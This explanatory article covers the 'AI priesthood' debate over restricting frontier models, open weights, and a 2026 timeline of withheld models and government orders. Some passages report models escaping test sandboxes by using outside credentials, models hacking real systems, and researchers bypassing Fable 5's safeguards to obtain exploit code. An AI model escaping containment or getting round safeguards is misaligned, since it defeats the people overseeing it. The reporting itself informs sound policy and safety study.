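# The AI "priesthood" concern: will a few trusted developers hold the strongest AI, and do open weights prevent it?

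## What is the "priesthood" concern?

The AI priesthood concern is the worry that a small, self-selected group will control who may use the most capable artificial intelligence and will define what counts as safe. People who voice it usually mean a few American companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, and the firms, officials and researchers those companies choose to trust. People who reject it usually point to models that anyone can download. They argue that no small group can keep strong AI to itself if members of the public can run it on their own machines and share copies through websites such as Hugging Face.

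Written out as steps, the concern runs like this:

1. AI becomes superhuman in fields where skill can do great harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens.
2. General release becomes unacceptable, because offering such a system to every paying customer would arm too many dangerous people.
3. The system is still far too useful to lock away, so someone must choose which users to trust with it.
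4. The choosers are the developers and their allies, who already hold the system and know the most about it.
5. Capability and authority therefore collect in one small group, which has the strongest tools and also decides who else is safe enough to share them.

The argument rests on two forecasts, that AI will become superhumanly skilled and that releasing it will be unacceptable, and either could be wrong. If both are right, it follows almost automatically that someone must choose who gets access, since a developer that serves some people and refuses others is applying a criterion. But it doesn't follow that developers should be the ones to choose, because a legislature, regulator or court could do it instead.

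The conclusion also depends on the restriction lasting, an assumption people seldom state. A company that holds a model back for six weeks while software makers fix their products has used power over others, but it has hardly created a permanent elite. If every new model is first restricted this way, however, the group with early access always stays one model ahead of everyone else, no matter how short each restriction is.

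### Where the word comes from

Complaints about a computer priesthood are older than the personal computer. Levy (1984), in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, describes the IBM 704 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1959, a machine that cost several million dollars and filled a room. Users with official clearance submitted their programs to operators, who punched them onto cards and ran them, and the results came back hours or sometimes days later. Even these users generally could not touch the machine. Levy writes that people commonly called its attendants a priesthood, with the users as acolytes. Access was restricted because the machine was fragile, not because the knowledge was considered dangerous. The air-conditioning often failed, and three engineers then had to run in and pull the covers off before the insides melted.

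By 1974, when Nelson self-published *Computer Lib / Dream Machines*, the complaint had moved from access to the machine to access to knowledge about it. Nelson, a self-described computer fan, objected to insiders who gave unintelligible answers to questions, and he reported that members of Congress could not get information out of the government's own computers. He blamed the tendency of any profession to hoard what it knows, rather than a plot, and thought that if the computer had grown out of the telegraph, perhaps librarians would have hoarded it just as much. He still concluded that "Guardianship of the computer can no longer be left to a priesthood." The first personal computer kit, the Altair, went on sale shortly afterwards, and cheap machines gave people much of what Nelson had asked for. That precedent probably explains some of the confidence that people now place in downloadable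 AI.

Nuclear engineers came to the same word by asking for guardians rather than warning against them. Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American reactor research, from 1955 to 1973. *Alvin M. Weinberg* (Roberto and Nestor, 2014) portrays him as a tireless promoter of nuclear power who nonetheless conceded that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain". He set out the bargain in the journal *Science* in 1972. The engineers offer an inexhaustible source of energy, and in return society has to keep its institutions watchful and stable for far longer than it ever has. In that article he applied the word "priesthood" to soldiers, describing a "military priesthood" that guards against the inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. The Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Alvin Weinberg* credits him with the broader phrase "nuclear priesthood", which may come from elsewhere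 in his work or may be a loose paraphrase of this passage. Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* (1951) had already depicted a priesthood that ruled backward planets through its command of nuclear technology.

Weinberg's later paper, *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, estimates that a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year. A company with one reactor can accept that risk. But a world with 10,000 reactors should expect 10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.5 meltdowns a year, or one every two years, and Weinberg doubted that the industry would survive that. He proposed confining America's reactors to perhaps a hundred isolated sites, with wartime-like security and a professional "cadre" of some 200,000 people to run them. He admitted that this would sacrifice freedom for order, but only within the sites. The second step of the AI argument relies on a similar multiplication, since a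 risk that looks negligible for one user may look intolerable across hundreds of millions.

The analogy fails in one respect, however. Weinberg's cadre would have kept the plutonium while everyone else still received the electricity, but an AI company can keep its model and also refuse to let someone use it.

The sharpest reply to Weinberg came from Knesse, who feared reactors more than Weinberg did. In *The Faustian Bargain*, a statement to the US Atomic Energy Commission, Knesse argued that "technical people, be they physicists or economists" cannot legitimately decide to create hazards that will outlast every known government, and that only representative government can. He wanted Congress to vote openly on the matter after hearings before a committee with broad responsibilities rather than a specialised one. Knesse was a cost-benefit analyst by profession, so his argument ruled him out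 as well as the engineers. It also applies directly to AI, since one can accept everything developers say about the danger and still deny that it entitles developers to make the decision.

### The word in arguments about AI

Today the word "priesthood" is used mostly by critics, and companies that restrict a model do not apply it to themselves. Weinberg could use it without meaning an insult, but a later speaker at the National Press Club blamed the world's lingering faith in nuclear weapons on a priesthood and its "catechism", and people now apply the word to AI in roughly that tone. It is an accusation that also implies secrecy and dogma, which a critic ought to show separately.

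*AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, an essay from February 2026, contrasts "builders", who learn by releasing things, with "priests", who claim a special moral or intellectual right to interpret a technology and act as its custodians. The priests sincerely believe that AI may be catastrophic and conclude that someone must be its steward. But a company that thinks the technology is too dangerous to spread must also stay in the lead, since stepping back would mean losing control of it, so its call for a general slowdown becomes a call for everyone else to slow down. The essay describes a pattern in which OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to DeepMind, Anthropic began as a counterweight to OpenAI, and each then took on the role of guardian. It proposes pluralism, meaning many competing institutions, arguing that nobody knows where AI is heading and that rivals will catch one another's mistakes.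 An editor's note adds that none of this is an argument against AI safety. The essay also claims that priesthoods bring stagnation, but it gives no worked historical example.

The Dossier's *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers* argues that a "small, credentialed priesthood" of West Coast ideologues wants to limit AI to "trusted parties" of its own choosing. Its populist argument contrasts a teenager who cannot afford college but now has a first-rate AI tutor with officials who would make him ask permission to use it. The article also likens the gatekeepers' plans to Chinese state control. It says little about the hazards that lead developers to restrict AI. It does say there is no legitimate reason to gatekeep AI "indefinitely", which, read literally, leaves room for a short delay.

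A remedy for one complaint can leave the other unresolved. Five rival laboratories that each vetted their customers strictly would provide much of the pluralist competition the essay calls for, but the teenager in the Dossier article would still get nothing. The teenager would be content if a single company served everyone with an internet connection, though one institution would then still decide for the whole world what an AI may and may not do.

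Some critics raise the concern without using the word "priesthood". In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4.7 and published its scores beside those of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners in industry and government could use. Mythos scored higher on all eleven tests for which Anthropic gave both scores. In *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*, Romero (2026) took this as the start of a "non-democratic era" of AI and wondered why a company would tell the public about a model they could not use.

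### Open, closed and the frontier

The rebuttal from downloadable models depends on a few terms that people often blur.

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Running the model to get answers or actions is called *inference*, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it. A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls, as with ChatGPT or Claude. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A model that runs on the user's own hardware is a *local model*.

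*Open-source AI* is a stricter standard than open weights. Under the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a body that sets such standards for software, a developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the model, detailed information about the training data, and the legal freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) compares open-source AI to a cookbook, and open weights to a frozen dinner with its ingredients printed on the box, which feeds you but doesn't teach you to cook. Most of what people casually call open source is only open-weight. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires.

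The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time, and the *public frontier* counts only models that outsiders can use. Under *restricted access*, a developer keeps its best model for approved users, which can leave the frontier higher than the public frontier, as happened with Mythos Preview. A closed model isn't necessarily restricted, since almost anyone can sign up for ChatGPT, which is closed. Open-weight models have so far trailed closed ones. Mozilla notes that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open-weight models held the next four.

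### Three things a group can monopolise

A priesthood might monopolize the use of a model, the possession of its weights, or the ability to train the next one.

A university laboratory that studies how AI handles medical records might subscribe to a closed model in its first year. It then has *use*: it can run its experiments, but the provider sets the terms. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out that providers can monitor their users, impose new restrictions, raise prices or withdraw access altogether. Many organisations are in this position. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection, describes such access as renting and reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American enterprises call from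 their own software in live use.

In its second year the laboratory downloads GLM-5.2, which Blaze Media listed in July 2026 among the strongest open-weight models, and so it now *holds the weights*. The model has 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Storing them at one byte each takes 744 gigabytes of memory, and running the model takes more, so the laboratory has to buy or rent powerful machines. But the patient records never leave the building, the researchers can study the model's inner workings and retrain it for their own purposes, and no company can take the copy back.

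The laboratory can adjust GLM-5.2 for medical records, but it can't move on to *training the next model*. A successor that is better at everything requires a great deal of money, as well as data and methods that the developers of the strongest open-weight models mostly keep to themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one funding round, and its competitor Moonshot raised about $2 billion. Training also requires advanced chips and large data centres, which few organisations have. If the developers stopped publishing weights, the laboratory would keep the model it has, but that model would become outdated.

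Open weights therefore break the monopoly on possessing and using the released models, but do little about the monopoly on training. Truthout's critique starts from this point, describing a "two-tier arrangement" in which downloadable models may spread through the whole economy while ownership of the most powerful systems stays at the top.

Public institutions can sometimes overcome the barrier to training. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A university could join a similar effort. To weaken a priesthood, though, the consortium would have to build a model that competes with the best closed ones, and build another every few months.

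## Why would developers restrict their strongest systems?

The companies that train the best closed models usually cite safety as their reason for keeping some of them from the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefly made this case on 27 July 2026, in a statement intended mainly to deny that he wanted open-weight models banned.

### Amodei's position in July 2026

Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, had started the argument by coming close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration began to consider action against open models. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open models, but Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics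 including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reach the people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

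His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He doesn't care whether that government publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for an army. The case for restricting public access comes from his second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against what their developers and users intend.

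He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to pass safety tests before release. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it.

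These measures would hinder open models more than the denial of a ban suggests. The first two would slow the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest weights. The third applies equally to open and closed models but may be harder for an open model to pass. If testers discover that a closed model helps people make pathogens, its developer can add a filter and try again. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to remove the ability itself or find a safeguard that users cannot strip out. Amodei thinks research on training models in modules may help, and he wants tests to determine whether open models are riskier.

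### The safety case, premise by premise

Developers may restrict a model because its useful abilities come with dangerous ones. A defender has to find a flaw in a program before repairing it, and an attacker looks for the same flaw. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Its *System Card* (2026) says the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

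This is truer of a model's weights than of the service a company builds on them. Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable, the public version, blocks high-risk security work and most biology research, and sends those requests to an older model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations that pass a verification programme can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The public therefore keeps most of the useful abilities, though biologists without approval lose many that would help their work.

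The split works only while the developer controls access. A company that runs the model can filter requests, look for suspicious patterns across them and ban accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these controls. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it at little cost, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

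Controlling access still doesn't stop misuse. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described several actors who had used Claude for purposes ranging from weapons development to fraud. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that two months later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for them. A closed model with poor filters may therefore be nearly as easy to abuse as a downloadable one, except that its developer can notice and respond.

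Developers cannot recall released weights, but they can still limit access to a model if they keep its weights private. This mattered in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 within days of its public release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that officials lifted the limits after Anthropic added filters that caught more hacking requests. If Anthropic had released the weights, officials could not have restricted access to the model. But irreversibility alone would be a reason not to release any model, however harmless, so the argument should apply only to models above some threshold of danger. It is also much weaker once people can already download an equally capable model.

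Another reason to restrict a system is to give defenders time. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through *Project Glasswing*, promising the people who protect critical software "a head start". The independent developer Willison, who was not a partner, found the security risks credible and the extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

A head start makes most sense when repairs are quick. Amodei worries that in biology a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years at best. By that reasoning, a restriction meant to give defenders time could last for years. Anthropic's stated condition for wider release was having safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, rather than finishing repairs. It released a public version less than three months after setting that condition, according to Axios'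 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The last premise does not depend on malicious users. A model with unsolved alignment problems may do harm no matter who uses it, and its developer can't correct copies that other people hold. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. Anthropic later tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on tasks that were mostly impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the corrected version, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, people could have kept running the worse version indefinitely.

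This premise also weakens the case for relying on a trusted group. Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misbehaving by itself, and developers have had trouble containing their own systems. CyberScoop reports that during one summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Anyone who takes alignment problems seriously should therefore want limits on what developers do with a model internally. Anthropic has accepted this to some extent, since it held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely.

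### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the general form of arguments like this one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The secret would soon have got out, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass.

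Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

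An AI that could guide any user through making a pandemic virus would fit his "easy nukes" category, in which individuals can too easily cause destruction. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview did not fit this category. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It withheld the model largely because of the model's hacking skills.

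Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Suppose, for example, that a million such people exist and that the number needed to cause a catastrophe is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the million helps only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million, which has a probability of log₁₀(2) ÷ 6, or about 5%. A screening system that caught 90% of these people would reduce the risk by only a sixth.

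If a model really were a black ball, ordinary customer checks would achieve little, and access would have to be either extremely narrow or almost perfectly filtered. The damage from fraud or routine hacking, however, grows roughly in proportion to the number of offenders, so stopping half of them prevents about half the harm. Most of the misuse that developers have reported so far is closer to fraud and routine hacking, which supports much milder restrictions.

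Bostrom suggests something like a closed model for DNA synthesis. Instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, society could have a small number of "closely monitored providers" make DNA to order. He also expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need specialists and special equipment, and that screening those specialists could buy time for other measures. But he regards secrecy as a stopgap, because other people will rediscover what one group hides. His general remedy is intensive surveillance by states and effective global governance, which is far more drastic than restricted access.

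Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident that it's false. Nor does he say that the remedy would be worth the risks. Surveillance could protect despots, and a world government would be a single point of failure. Someone who uses his paper to defend a company's decision to limit access to selected customers accepts his account of the danger but leaves out his remedy. They also overlook that the providers in his example are "closely monitored".

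### Who should do the choosing?

The premises in the safety case are all about models, weights and misuse, so accepting the danger doesn't settle who should decide. Knesse raised the same objection to the nuclear engineers.

The strongest practical argument for letting developers decide is speed. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced on 7 April that it would withhold the model. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. Somebody had to decide in those six weeks, and the people who had tested the model were the obvious candidates. That is a good reason to let developers make the first decision, but a poor reason to let them make all the later ones.

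A developer can also know what its model can do without knowing who should have it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the partners as organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, in most cases one affecting more than 100 million people. A national cybersecurity agency could apply that criterion at least as well. It could also publish the rule in advance and hear appeals from organisations it turned down, while the developer kept running the servers and filters. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's scaling policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. Outsiders had no rule to check that decision against, though it may well have been right.

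Amodei supports government oversight of AI companies. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote in a November essay, which the blogger Zvi quotes and criticises in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In June he had proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test large models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a release, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

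The proposal would take away developers' power to decide whether a model may be released, but not their power to decide which customers may use it. Similarly, the aviation regulator certifies aircraft but leaves the passenger list to the airline. Critics who complain of a priesthood mostly object to developers choosing who gets access.

Handing that list to a government would bring its own dangers. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht imagines an intelligence agency that wants to exploit software flaws before anyone repairs them, and an administration that uses access to AI as leverage in trade talks. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary process that would let federal agencies examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. An independent body with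 published criteria would avoid some of these problems but would probably be slower.

### Reasons other than safety

A developer might also restrict a harmless model to save computing power. Running a frontier model takes so much that each new customer competes with existing ones for chips. Leicht describes Anthropic as so short of capacity that it was seeking deals for underused data centres, including one with its rival xAI. He doesn't expect falling costs to solve the shortage, since they make last year's abilities cheap while the newest model keeps getting more expensive to run.

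Another reason is to limit distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. If a competitor can copy much of a model's ability this way within six months, the original developer has six months to earn back the cost of the research. Leicht therefore expects more identity checks and narrower access, regardless of what happens with misuse. Anthropic says the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. It also defends them on safety grounds, because a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

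High prices can limit access even without a list of approved users. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In April, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Anthropic's Opus model, according to the LessWrong post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the public Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. In November, Anthropic set the same standard price, $8 and $40, for the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2.

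Governments may push a company to restrict its systems more than it wants to, as happened with Fable 5. The pressure need not be about safety. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the US government using economic coercion to regain control of frontier AI. It cites the decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

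### Telling the motives apart

A company with purely commercial motives would still talk about safety, so a developer's statements about safety are weak evidence of its motives. Its actions are better evidence, particularly when safety and profit would lead it to make different choices.

Anthropic seems to separate Fable from Mythos for safety reasons. A company that was only short of chips would limit how much people used the model, whether they asked about viruses or spreadsheets. The two models also have the same price, so Anthropic is unlikely to be restricting Mythos in order to charge more per token. Its motive is less clear in letting enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 without verification through a product that scans code for flaws. This may be a safe way to spread a defensive tool, but it also gives large companies a reason to buy the enterprise plan. Anthropic's decision to limit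 some of the new models' AI research skills is similarly ambiguous, since it could both slow dangerous self-improvement and deny rivals a useful tool.

Outside testing showed that Anthropic had not invented the threat. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview, once it had access to a network, could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems by itself. The test systems had no active defenders, so the institute could not say how the model would do against well-protected ones. A company confident in its safety reasons should welcome such tests every time. However, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, covered the first reported case of Anthropic leaving the institute out before a release. The institute did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 two months later.

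A developer's willingness to lose money is better evidence of its motives than any statement. Anthropic announced its pause on general releases of new frontier models eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors had strong reason to want new products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei spoke of "costly delays". Zvi thinks the company's wider record is mixed because it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to.

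Lobbying is harder to interpret because a rule can cost a company money and still leave it better off than its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, which Sacks and others call regulatory capture. But Anthropic has also backed rules that would bind it. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent testing every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic still supported an independent examiner that blocked a new Claude model and cleared an open-weight competitor.

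## Who was kept from the strongest models in 2026, and who decided?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld a model from the general public at some point between April and December 2026, and the US government intervened twice. The table lists the main cases by date.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Who decided | Stated reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Public model of the same class after nine weeks |
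| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified security workers and teams | OpenAI | Helping defenders while preventing misuse | Open-ended |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of Anthropic's partners | Anthropic | Fewer safeguards than the public version | Open-ended; applications since October |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody at first | US government, by order | National security | 18 days; 14 for Mythos 5 at some US institutions |
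| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations | OpenAI, at the US government's request | The request, and further testing | 13 days |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Google | Skills useful for both defence and attack | No end date given |
| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected security companies | Google | Cyber defence | About two weeks |
| 30 November (announced) | New Claude frontier models | No general customers | Anthropic | Misuse filters not good enough | Continuing |

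### What developers decided alone

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Nine weeks later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The public could now use the model for tasks such as writing a novel or preparing a tax return, but security testers without Anthropic's approval still could not use Mythos 5.

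OpenAI admitted far more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive about security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

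OpenAI illustrates the effect of approval with a web-programming tool's flaw, which had been public since December 2025. In the example, a defender wants to test a repair and asks GPT-5.5 to demonstrate the attack. The ordinary version flags or declines the request and may point the user to the programme. Because the flaw was already public, the restriction mainly affects people who lack the skill or time to write the demonstration themselves.

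In July, Google DeepMind (2026) limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it described as lightweight, to governments and trusted partners because attackers could also use its capabilities. Google restricted the much more capable Gemini 4 Carbon only briefly. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that selected security companies got it in late October. About two weeks later, Google opened it to anyone with a $100-a-month subscription, and it is giving 10,000 scientists six months of free access. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users first, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported in September.

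Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models is harder to measure. Amodei disclosed it on 30 November, writing that it had pushed back "some model launches" and would last until the company's misuse filters improved, according to CyberScoop. He announced a separate six-week delay in the same essay, but that postponed the early training of a future model and did not reduce customers' access. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Fable and Mythos.

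Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The complaint applies equally to the release pause, since customers cannot tell how strong the delayed models are or how much the filters must improve.

### The order of 12 June

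The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

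The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's cloud division was a launch partner in Glasswing, so the report that led to the shutdown for everyone came from a member of the trusted group.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order removed almost nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though, and the government had some reason to worry. The AI Safety Newsletter argues that an easy way around the model's safeguards could be serious, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to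 release without them. Even so, a ban on foreigners was a strange remedy, since an American criminal could have used the same workaround.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for treating an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. One of the two provisions the department cited for the order concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner in the world.

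On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, listed in an annex to a letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter and notes that it did not mention Fable 5, the version that ordinary customers had used. For the next few days, the listed companies and government agencies had the less restricted model while the public had neither. That comes close to what critics of a priesthood describe, except that a cabinet secretary had approved the list.

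Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies the government would select. Lutnick said he could change the list of selected companies at any time and bring back the licence requirement, according to The State of AI. Foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access, and European officials said they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

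Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to more partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

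### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's first concession to Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 and calls the organisations "government-approved", which implies a stronger role for officials than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Anyone could use the model by 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

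OpenAI could in principle have refused the government's request, but the government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. OpenAI called its compliance "the strongest path to broader availability". The request probably had much of the force of an order, but it left customers who lost out with less to challenge in court than an order would have.

But OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. Although it judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own rules, it said that no test could capture every way people might use the model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It might have held a short preview even if nobody had asked for one.

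### Who qualified, and who could appeal

At first Anthropic chose most of Glasswing's members itself, but maintainers of open-source software could apply. On 6 October it opened a larger verification programme, in which security teams can apply for three levels of access, and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of those levels. Anthropic was still running the programme then, although its April announcement had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

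OpenAI checks applicants' identities and vets government agencies the same way as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). That is a point in its favour, since a government that can skip vetting has less reason to care how long others wait for access. The original programme also had a level above ordinary verification, for researchers who needed still more capable or permissive models. They could express interest, but OpenAI admitted them by invitation only.

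Google published no selection criteria when it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). It has since set conditions for members of the scheme described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Members may give the models only to their internal security teams, must track which employees use them, and may not share or resell access. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners and adds a requirement for protections such as multi-factor authentication.

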